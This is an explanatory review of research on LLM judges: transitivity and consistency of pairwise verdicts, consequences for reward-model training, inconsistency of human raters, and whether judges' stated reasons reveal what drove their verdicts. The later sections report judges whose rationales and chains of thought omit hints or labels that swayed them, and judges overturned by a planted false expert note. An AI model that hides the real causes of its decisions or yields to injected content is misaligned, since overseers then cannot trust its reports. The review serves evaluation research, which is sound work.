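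Most of the violations involved ties, and a tie violation need not be a mistake. Suppose three answers have true quality scores of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, and the judge can only detect gaps of 0.3 or more. It will call the best and middle answers equal, call the middle and worst answers equal, and correctly prefer the best to the worst. That counts as a violation, although the judge did as well as it could given the smallest gap it can detect.

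### What a cycle does to a reward model

True cycles cause more trouble than ties when the labels are used for training. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits these labels best only when it gives all three answers equal rewards. This is because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its observed number. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it averages 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 wins when compared once with each. Equal rewards predict the same total, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

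The reward model therefore learns what it would have learned from a judge with no preferences. Collecting more labels would not help, because the percentages would stay the same.

An example of a tie violation is a judge that splits 50/50 between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put A about 0.27 above B and B about 0.27 above C. This spreads the known difference between A and C over the two steps and keeps the right order.

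In practice, the three rewards in a cycle would not be exactly equal, because a reward model scores answers by features they share with thousands of others. But the cycle's labels would still only push the rewards in conflicting directions. Many teams would never notice the problem, because their datasets have two answers per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. To test for transitivity, they would have to generate at least one more answer for a sample of prompts and compare every pair of answers to each prompt.

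### Counting the verdicts that have to change

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* defines two measures based on these ideas. Its test set has 650 questions with six answers each. That makes 15 pairs of answers per question, and judging each pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs that fail the swap test. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

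On the easier set, where six different models wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an instability of 7.2% and needed 1.1 changes per question. The next table shows results for the harder set, where one model wrote all six answers. The last column is the instability multiplied by 15.

| Judge | Pairs with different verdicts in the two orders | Changes needed per question | Changes needed because of order alone |
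|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 7.87 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |

According to the study's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The study's results support that figure for Gemini, but the failure rate they report for GPT-5-Chat is 43.6%.

The last column shows why the ranking measure adds little to a swap test. If a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, no ranking can fit both verdicts, so at least one of them has to change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these reversals account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per question. Contradictions between different pairs, which the measure was meant to reveal, account for only the remaining 0.33.

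One of the study's remedies, which takes little extra computation, was to have the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs. This reduced instability by 16% and the number of changes by 11%, which suggests that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair. Having several copies of a model debate the verdict usually made consistency worse.

### Contradictions that averaging does not remove

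Two studies from 2026 found contradictions that more runs do not average away.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to put prices on preferences. Each prompt described what a person wanted from a flight, a flat or a hotel room. In some prompts, they asked for the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they gave two offers with prices and asked how far the second price would have to move for the person to like both offers equally.

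If a model's replies all follow from one utility function (a fixed value for every item), the values they imply must be consistent. Suppose the replies put the value of flight X at $400 and flight Y at $500, and the listed prices are $350 and $420. X is then worth $50 more than it costs, and Y $80 more. If asked directly how much the price of Y could rise before the person stopped preferring it to X, the model should answer $30.

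The researchers asked each question 15 times, averaged the replies, and searched for the item values that best reproduced all the averages. They did this for each of nine combinations of product and preference description. Five of the models failed the test in all nine. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four, but this is probably because its replies were noisy, since its remaining error on hotels was the largest of all, at 45% of the price. For flights and flats, the remaining errors were only 1.6% to 6.1%.

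Most of the disagreement was between the two ways of asking. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the prices for single items clearly favoured one offer and the direct answer clearly favoured the other. When Ford and colleagues instead compared the direct answer with a chain of steps through a third offer, which is closer to a test of transitivity, they found such reversals in at most 4% of cases. This matches the gap between scores and comparisons in LLM judging, but the study covered shopping decisions, not the quality of answers, and had no human participants for comparison.

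In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied transitivity by having seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the models could not declare a tie.

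Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B or between B and C. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models broke this rule more often than noise around any single ranking could explain. The excess remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the items fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

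Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose a model follows A > B > C in a third of its runs, B > C > A in another third and C > A > B in the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of the runs, which is almost the cycle that left the reward model with nothing to learn. More runs would measure this cycle more precisely but would not remove it. Pooling labels from three human raters can also produce a cycle, even if each rater's preferences are consistent.

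A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture collapsed into one ranking, so the violations there probably have another cause.

### Deleting the contradictory labels

One remedy is to find the labels that create cycles and drop them before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ELSPR* on data for training a judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of answers from 14 models, seeing each pair in both orders. For each question, the researchers drew an arrow from the loser to the winner of every pair, or arrows in both directions if the verdict depended on the order. They then looked for groups in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other, since every such group contains a cycle. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and deleted the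 labels that disagreed with this ranking. This removed about 20% of the data.

A small Qwen model had a non-transitivity rate of 64.3% when fine-tuned on the full data and 50.5% when fine-tuned on the cleaned data. Deleting a random 20% of the data made little difference, so the improvement depended on which labels were removed.

The rate is the share of *answers* that belong to a looped group, not the share of wrong verdicts, so even 50.5% may be less alarming than it sounds. If seven answers are in perfect order except that the worst beats the best, that one verdict out of 21 puts all seven in a loop, and the rate for the question is 100%. Verdicts that change with the order in which the answers are shown also create loops under this method.

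After deletion, agreement with human raters rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain of roughly four questions on a test of about 650. The gain was small because the method keeps the labels that agree with the large model's overall ranking and removes the exceptions. If that model usually favours long answers, the exceptions will include the pairs on which it correctly chose a short one. Majority voting can discard correct verdicts in the same way.

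### A consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass every consistency test so far but be useless for judging quality. It would give the same verdict on every run, whichever answer came first and however the prompt was worded. Its preferences would be transitive because it ranks answers by length. If it also scored answers by word count, its scores would always agree with its comparisons.

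A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once if the answers have a true order, so contradictions set a minimum error rate. In practice, consistent judges also tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known labels. But those judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is a reason to distrust a very unstable judge, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between two good ones.

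Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual consistency figures mainly reflect reversals on close pairs, which do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict on a pair with a true reward gap of Δ changes the log-likelihood by exactly |Δ|. With a gap of 0.1, the better answer should win only 52.5% of the time. With a gap of 3, it should win 95% of the time, and a reversal has thirty times the effect on the log-likelihood. Overall flip rates count both reversals equally, and judges mostly reverse themselves on close pairs.

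Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs, but the more a judge's errors fell on pairs whose items were far apart, the worse the overall ranking it produced.

They then had six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google rank 200 school reading texts by how easy they are to understand and 200 student essays by quality. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%. Yet their rankings matched the human one almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. No judge produced true cycles, and nearly all the violations of transitivity came from ties, as in *TrustJudge*.

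Across both sets of texts, the correlation with ranking accuracy was 0.90 for consistency on distant pairs, 0.25 for consistency on close pairs and 0.56 for consistency on all pairs. Only the correlation for distant pairs was statistically significant, and with 12 data points the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Educational texts may also differ from chatbot answers. Still, the advice to measure consistency separately for close and distant pairs is sound, and it is easy to follow when a team has a rough ranking of its answers.

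But judges are also used for more than ranking. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the systems being compared are nearly equal, and a team that samples several answers from one policy gets mostly close pairs. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are also common among nearly equal options.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides evidence that errors on close pairs in training data can damage a reward model. Wu trained reward models on data from Anthropic after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. The ranking argument would suggest nearly the opposite. The test was harsher than ordinary inconsistency, because a judge that guesses on close pairs gets only about half of them wrong. But a judge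 with a steady bias, such as a preference for length, could come much closer to reversing them all.

### How consistent the raters are

Checking a judge against human labels assumes that the labels are better than the judge, but human raters also contradict themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a scale up to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

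The figure for PluriHarms, a dataset that rates how harmful prompts are, was 35.7%, but this overstates the problem. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves found that four of these differed enough in meaning that one prompt should have scored higher. On the three equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. Some of the contradictions were extreme. One rater gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

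Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of dropping the less consistent raters. The majority label, harmful or not, changed for 18.6% of prompts, because the less consistent raters had given lower harm scores on average. This shows how much the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

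Raters may not remember which answer they chose. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain the choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as their choice. They did not notice the swap in 91% of these trials. The same people agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs.

On the hard questions in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 20 graduate students had an instability of 33.2%, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't establish that LLM judges are more consistent than people, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students. The human figure therefore includes differences of opinion between people, while Gemini's comes from one model. Even with this disadvantage, the students were more consistent than GPT-5-Chat (43.6%).

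### Validating the judge on human labels

Human labels remain necessary because consistency tests cannot expose a judge that always prefers the longer answer. To catch such a judge, the labelled sample has to be balanced for length. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the labelled pairs, the judge will reach 80% accuracy. If the team picks pairs so that the longer answer is better in exactly half of them, its accuracy will be 50%. Teams can balance the sample in the same way for other features that might sway the judge, such as formatting or a confident tone.

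Several raters should label each pair, since their disagreement limits how often the judge can agree with them. On a pair that raters split 55 to 45, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen rater only 55% of the time. Low agreement on such pairs is therefore weak evidence against the judge, but it is a serious warning on pairs where nearly all raters chose the same answer. Showing raters a few pairs twice, some days apart, will also show how reliable the labels are.

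The sample has to be large enough for the decision at hand. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to reject a poor judge, but not to choose between two judges that are three points apart.

These checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning with perfect consistency. Repeating the question will not reveal the difference, so the team has to ask both the raters and the judge what they were looking for.

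## Testing whether the stated reasons reveal what drove the verdict

A judge's account of what it was looking for can be convincing without being true, because most pairs contain good reasons for either verdict. If one answer about the tides is more thorough and the other is easier to follow, a judge can justify choosing the first for its detail or the second for its clarity. Either rationale would describe the answers accurately without showing whether the quality it cites affected the choice. People have the same difficulty. In Wu's experiment, most participants did not notice that their choice had been swapped, and they explained one they had not made.

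A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the verdict. Testing this takes an experiment, because reasons can fit the answers well without having caused the verdict. The team keeps the two answers, their order and the instructions fixed, and changes only a label that should not matter. For example, the team dates the first answer 2025 and the second 1950 in one prompt, then swaps the dates in the next. If the verdict changes more often than it does in reruns of an unchanged prompt, the dates are responsible for the difference. The team then checks whether the rationale mentions them.

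| | Rationale mentions the label | Rationale does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict moves with the label | The label had an effect, and a reader may be able to see it | The label had an effect that the rationale leaves out |
| Verdict stays the same | The rationale includes something that did not decide the verdict | No sign of a problem with this label |

Studies summarise the results by reporting how far verdicts move when the labels change (the verdict shift rate) and what share of rationales mention the label (the cue acknowledgement rate). A judge can pass this test and still write unfaithful rationales, because something other than the label may have driven its verdicts.

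### From hints in exam questions to reasoning models

The test comes from research on chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

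Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found for the same model. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgement, so the difference does not show that the model had become more likely to acknowledge hints.

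The method researchers use to count acknowledgements can affect the results as much as which model they test. Young applied two methods to the same cases. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the hint. The second searched for keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the first method found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the second in 97.3%. A chain of thought can contain the word "professor" without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

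Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and counted how often the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to them. Such statements were less common in all 15 models when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They were also less common when the models had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. A judge whose reasoning mentions every plain label might therefore still omit a file name or a signature.

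A judge's written rationale may also omit what its chain of thought contains. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, although final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and may omit the hint for that reason. A team that saves only the final rationale may lose evidence of what drove the verdict. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the raw chain of thought from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation shown to users, and point out that each step can lose or distort information.

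The main objection to the test is that omitting a cause is different from giving a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short explanation must omit most of what influenced an answer. They took chains of thought that did not mention a decisive hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written reasoning had affected the result even though it was incomplete.

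They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint came from a professor, at least one of 16 samples from a small Gemma model mentioned it close to 90% of the time, which they take as a sign of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. But a mention rate of 13% per sample would produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. At that rate, a team that reads one rationale per verdict, as teams normally do, would still miss the hint most of the time. Extra samples made little difference for metadata hints, which are closer to the labels in a judging prompt.

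The objection limits what the test can show. A rationale that leaves out the label may still describe the judge's other reasons correctly, and those reasons may help someone find a mistake. But it cannot be used to rule out that the label affected the verdict.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) applied the test to judging in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short creative texts. Each text had an invented label giving its source (human, expert, LLM or unknown), its date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Six judges compared each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers swapped the labels but left the texts in place, so position bias alone could not change the verdict.

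These are the results for the date labels, 2025 against 1950, for five of the judges. The shifts are in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift, creative texts | Rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
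| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted the most on creative texts, by 71 points, and never mentioned the date. Education labels also had large effects. Qwen3-235B shifted by 74 points towards stories by "educated" authors and mentioned education in 13% of its rationales. Judges generally preferred texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as LLM-written, and almost never mentioned the source. Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points in either direction, and no judge mentioned them.

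The title is too strong, since two of the judges mentioned the date in around half of their rationales on factual answers. Those two judges still shifted as much as most of the others, so mentioning a label evidently does not stop it from affecting the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a shorter study, had already found the pattern. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with source and date labels, and no rationale mentioned a label. Its date shifts for GPT-4o are identical to those in the later study, 30 and 16 points, so they probably come from the same runs and should not count as a replication.

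### What the shift measures

Marioriyad and colleagues define verdict shift in two ways that can give very different numbers. In their methods section, it is the share of verdicts that reverse when the labels swap, but in the results captions, it is the difference in how often the judge picks the first text under the two arrangements.

*The Silent Judge* gives the underlying rates for GPT-4o. On factual answers, it picked the first one in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The difference is 30 points. But suppose b verdicts moved towards the older label. Then 30 + b must have moved towards the newer one, and the number of reversals is

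(30 + b) + b = 30 + 2b.

With the newer label on the first answer, the judge picked the second in only 28 pairs, so b can be at most 28. The share of reversed verdicts is therefore between 30% and 86%. The 30-point figure, though a minimum, is well beyond what chance would produce in 100 pairs.

The same arithmetic weakens the finding on gender. A judge that reversed 20 verdicts in favour of men and 20 in favour of women would have a shift of zero. The results rule out a large, consistent preference for one gender, but they do not support the study's conclusion that the judges ignored the labels. The source effects on factual answers were also small for GPT-4o, at 4 to 7 points for most comparisons, and could be partly due to chance.

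Whether a shift is a mistake depends on the label. The date of an answer about medicine or computers is some evidence of whether it is still correct, so a careful rater might also prefer the one from 2025. The prompt did not tell the judges to ignore dates. An invented date has much less bearing on the quality of a story, so the shifts on creative texts are better evidence of bias. This matters less for faithfulness, because a judge with a good reason to use the date should be able to state that reason.

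### Counting acknowledgement where it matters

The cue acknowledgement rate should be the share of *moved* verdicts whose rationales give the label as a reason:

acknowledgement = (moved verdicts whose rationale gives the label as a reason) / (all moved verdicts).

Young counted only cases where the answer changed, but Marioriyad and colleagues averaged over every rationale. For Qwen3-235B, 114 of the 200 rationales (57%) mentioned the date. If exactly 32 pairs reversed, 64 rationales belong to those pairs and 136 to the rest. The published average can't show how often Qwen mentioned the date when it changed the verdict, because the 114 mentions could include all 64 rationales from the reversed pairs or none of them.

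On factual answers, 46% of Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned the ethnicity labels, yet its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Some of these mentions may have been statements that ethnicity was irrelevant, which would count in the judge's favour.

GPT-4o's zero is easier to interpret, because no mentions overall means no mentions where the verdict changed. But the sample is small, and if the verdict changed on only 30 pairs, finding no mentions among them would be compatible with a true mention rate of up to about 10%.

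A team repeating the test should add a run without labels. From the two labelled runs alone, the team can tell that a verdict reversed but not which of the two verdicts the label changed. With the unlabelled run, it can find the labelled verdict that differs and read the rationale for that one. Rerunning each version several times would also separate the label's effect from random variation. The sample has to be large enough to contain a useful number of changed verdicts. If a label changes 10% of verdicts, a team needs about 1,000 labelled verdicts to get 100 rationales worth reading.

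### When the reason comes after the verdict

The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* had to output first the number of the better text and then the reason. A language model can base each word only on the text before it, and none of these judges was a reasoning model with a separate chain of thought. So if they followed the format, the stated reason could not have influenced the verdict.

Such an explanation can still be accurate, since whatever led the judge to pick the first text could also shape the reason it writes next. But the prompt made it unlikely that the judge would mention the date. The judge had to give a brief reason why the chosen text was better and, on the factual questions, to consider correctness and clarity, so a sentence about clarity fits the instructions. The study never asked the judges directly whether the date had affected them.

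GPT-4o's result is therefore good evidence that short reasons written after a verdict can hide a large effect. It is much weaker evidence about judges that reason first, as in the prompt Zheng and colleagues used for MT-Bench. Running the same pairs with the two fields swapped would have been an easy way to find out how much the order matters.

Reasons written before the verdict can affect it, but they may not. The models Turpin and colleagues tested also reasoned before answering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that a model often keeps writing its chain of thought long after it has settled on an answer. Similarly, a judge could pick the newer text at once and then write a comparison that leads to it.

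### Newer judges and a false expert

All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a setting that should make them harder to mislead. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and they could run code, query databases and inspect the agent's files. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict, then added a note in which a domain expert had supposedly reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned correct verdicts for every judge and on every dataset, in up to 40% of cases.

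The rationales varied in how openly they acknowledged the expert's note. In one case, the agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the agent because it deferred to the expert. The verdict was poor, though the rationale looked faithful. In another case, the judge confirmed that all 21 files had moved to new folders, but marked the sorting as wrong because some placements were "debatable". A reader who saw only that reason would not know that an expert's note had changed the result.

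Brown and colleagues had three language models classify the overturned verdicts. The three models attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus 4.7's to over-trust, meaning the judge reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. The study shows that recent judges are still easy to sway, but it did not report how often their rationales gave the note as a reason, so there is no acknowledgement rate to compare with GPT-4o's zero.

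An expert's confident opinion is more relevant than an author's age, and giving it some weight is not irrational. When Sonnet 4.6's original verdict was wrong, the opposite opinion was correct, and adding it fixed 30% of the errors. The 40% figure may also include some random variation. The researchers took the majority verdict from three runs with the note and three without, but they counted only verdicts that started out correct, so any random change in a pass-or-fail verdict would count as harm.

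### Five label conditions in one study

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) designed a more complete label test, which assesses verdicts and explanations separately and requires both to stay stable when only the labels change. They call this stability cue invariance and describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

Five small open-weight judges compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same LLM had written both summaries of a document, so there was little real difference between them. The standard labels presented summary 1 as the work of an LLM and summary 2 as the work of a traditional summarising program. The five conditions were

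- *blind*, with no labels,
- *truth*, with the standard labels,
- *flip*, with the labels swapped,
- *placebo*, with a credible-looking badge that carried no information, and
- *reveal-after*, with swapped labels first and the standard ones after the verdict.

The next table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 when it gave a verdict directly, followed by a short explanation.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
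|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels clearly affected these judges' verdicts. But if the judges had been following the labels, swapping them should have reversed the preference. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under both arrangements, and Qwen chose it 750 times under both. By Marioriyad and colleagues' measure, the shift between truth and flip is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. Most of the effect seems to be that judges lean towards summary 1 whenever the prompt contains any labels. That makes the verdicts unreliable, but it is weak evidence that the judges favour summaries with an LLM label.

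The study's main verdict measure hides this problem. It divides movement towards the label's favoured side by all movement, including movement into ties. These judges never called a tie when they gave a verdict directly, so all the net movement was in one direction and the measure could only be 0 or 1. A net shift of one verdict out of 1,000 towards the favoured side would have produced the same score of 1 as a shift of 500.

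For the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at pairs whose verdict was the same as in the blind condition. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the labelled and unlabelled versions as

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

The distance is 0 when two explanations are identical and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 correspond to cosine similarities of −0.50 to −0.62. That would be surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, and the study's other experiments produced distances of only 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may be on a different scale. Any distance also needs to be compared with the distance produced by a harmless change to the prompt, because a model may reword its explanation without changing its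 reasons.

On a second measure, an explanation scored 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other label. The highest average was about 0.43, for Mistral. By this definition, an average below 0.5 means that the explanations were more often closer to the other label. The study addresses the right question about explanations, but its results do not establish that the labels shaped them.

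The reveal-after results were larger, with direct judges changing 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the researchers corrected the swapped labels. However, any follow-up message can make a model revise its answer, regardless of content. The labels can also hardly explain all of Mistral's changes, since it had chosen summary 1 every time under both sets of labels.

### Fixing the evidence before the scores

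The study's remedy, called proof-before-preference, makes the judge record its evidence before it chooses. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and quotes the passages that support them. It cannot change these notes later, and it uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The sum of the scores determines the verdict, and the written justification must refer to the notes.

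With this method, the labels had almost no effect. With the standard labels, Gemma chose summary 1 in 39 pairs and summary 2 in 36. With the labels swapped, it chose summary 1 in 39 and summary 2 in 38. It called the rest, about 92% of pairs, ties. All five judges returned ties on 82% to 94% of pairs in the blind condition, and on nearly as many with labels. After a reveal, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

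Ties were mostly the right result here, since two raters who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and it would produce no useful preference data. The researchers would have to test the method on pairs with a clear winner to show that it does more than this. They had such pairs, on which judges preferred an LLM's summary to a traditional program's at least 97% of the time, but they report no separate results for evidence-first judging on them.

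Asking the judge to consider the same four criteria before deciding, without making it commit to any evidence, did not stop padding from swaying its verdicts. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 9% to 14% of verdicts moved towards the padded version under this prompt, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and at most 2% for proof-before-preference. A criterion such as completeness may give a judge a seemingly legitimate reason to reward length.

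Brown and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from a similar remedy. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list a task's requirements and pass the agent only if it could cite a specific piece of evidence for each one. The false expert note still overturned 16% of correct verdicts, compared with 18% without this procedure. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced the figure to 5%, but the note then also corrected fewer wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. The warning was written for this kind of note and might be less effective against others.

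Brown and colleagues' judges had to pass or fail the agent, so they could not avoid the note's influence by calling a tie. They also often had the right evidence already. Requiring a judge to cite the 200 database records does not help if it has counted them correctly but still defers to the expert.

### What fixed evidence can guarantee

Evidence-first judging can guarantee that the quotations are real, because a program can search for each one in the original text. It also leaves a record that a rater can check, which makes it easy to find mistakes such as praise for a fact that the answer gets wrong.

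It cannot guarantee that the judge chose the quotations fairly. Tapwal and colleagues' published prompt still contains the labels while the judge takes notes. A judge that favors one summary could quote its best sentences and the other's worst, and every quotation would be accurate. Telling the judge to use only the notes also doesn't ensure that it does. The study describes separate steps, but the published prompt combines them and asks for the verdict first. If a team used the prompt as printed, the judge might choose before writing any notes.

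A team can get stronger guarantees by changing what the judge sees. A program can remove names, dates and earlier reviews from the prompt so that these labels cannot affect the verdict. The team can also split the work into two calls, where the first reads the answers and writes notes, and the second scores the answers from the notes alone. To check that the notes matter, the team can swap the two answers' notes and see whether the verdict changes with them.

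Length, tone and style are harder to remove because they are part of the answers, so the team has to return to the causal test. For example, it can make one answer sound more confident without changing its facts, then check both the verdict and the reasons. This works only for features that someone has thought to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search by having a language model propose influences, varying the inputs to test each one, and keeping those that change decisions without appearing in the chain of thought. Across three decision tasks and seven models, it found the gender and race effects in hiring that earlier researchers had found by hand, along with new ones such as the formality of the writing.

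## Comparing the judge's reasons with an expert's

A team that has expert explanations for its preference pairs can check whether the judge noticed what the expert noticed, which is a more general test than one based on hidden labels. A correct verdict is weak evidence of this, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that training on verdicts alone reinforces any poor reasoning that accompanied a lucky guess.

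Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned the comparison into a number, which they call rationale consistency. Their paper, first posted in February 2026, uses 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations for each pair into separate points, from three to seven per pair. Each judge then compared the two answers and listed its five most important reasons. Another model matched the two lists and gave every expert point a score between 0 (missing, contradicted or only vaguely stated) and 1 (fully made). Each of the judge's reasons could count towards only one expert point, so a single broad complaint could not earn credit for several. For one pair,

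rationale consistency = (highest possible total of match scores) / (number of expert points),

and a judge's overall score is the average over all pairs.

### Two judges and one advertisement

In the paper's main example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit 100". Answer A has four slogans with hashtags, and answer B has three labelled options. The experts preferred B and made four points:

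- A never mentions the name Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate for these advertisements.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

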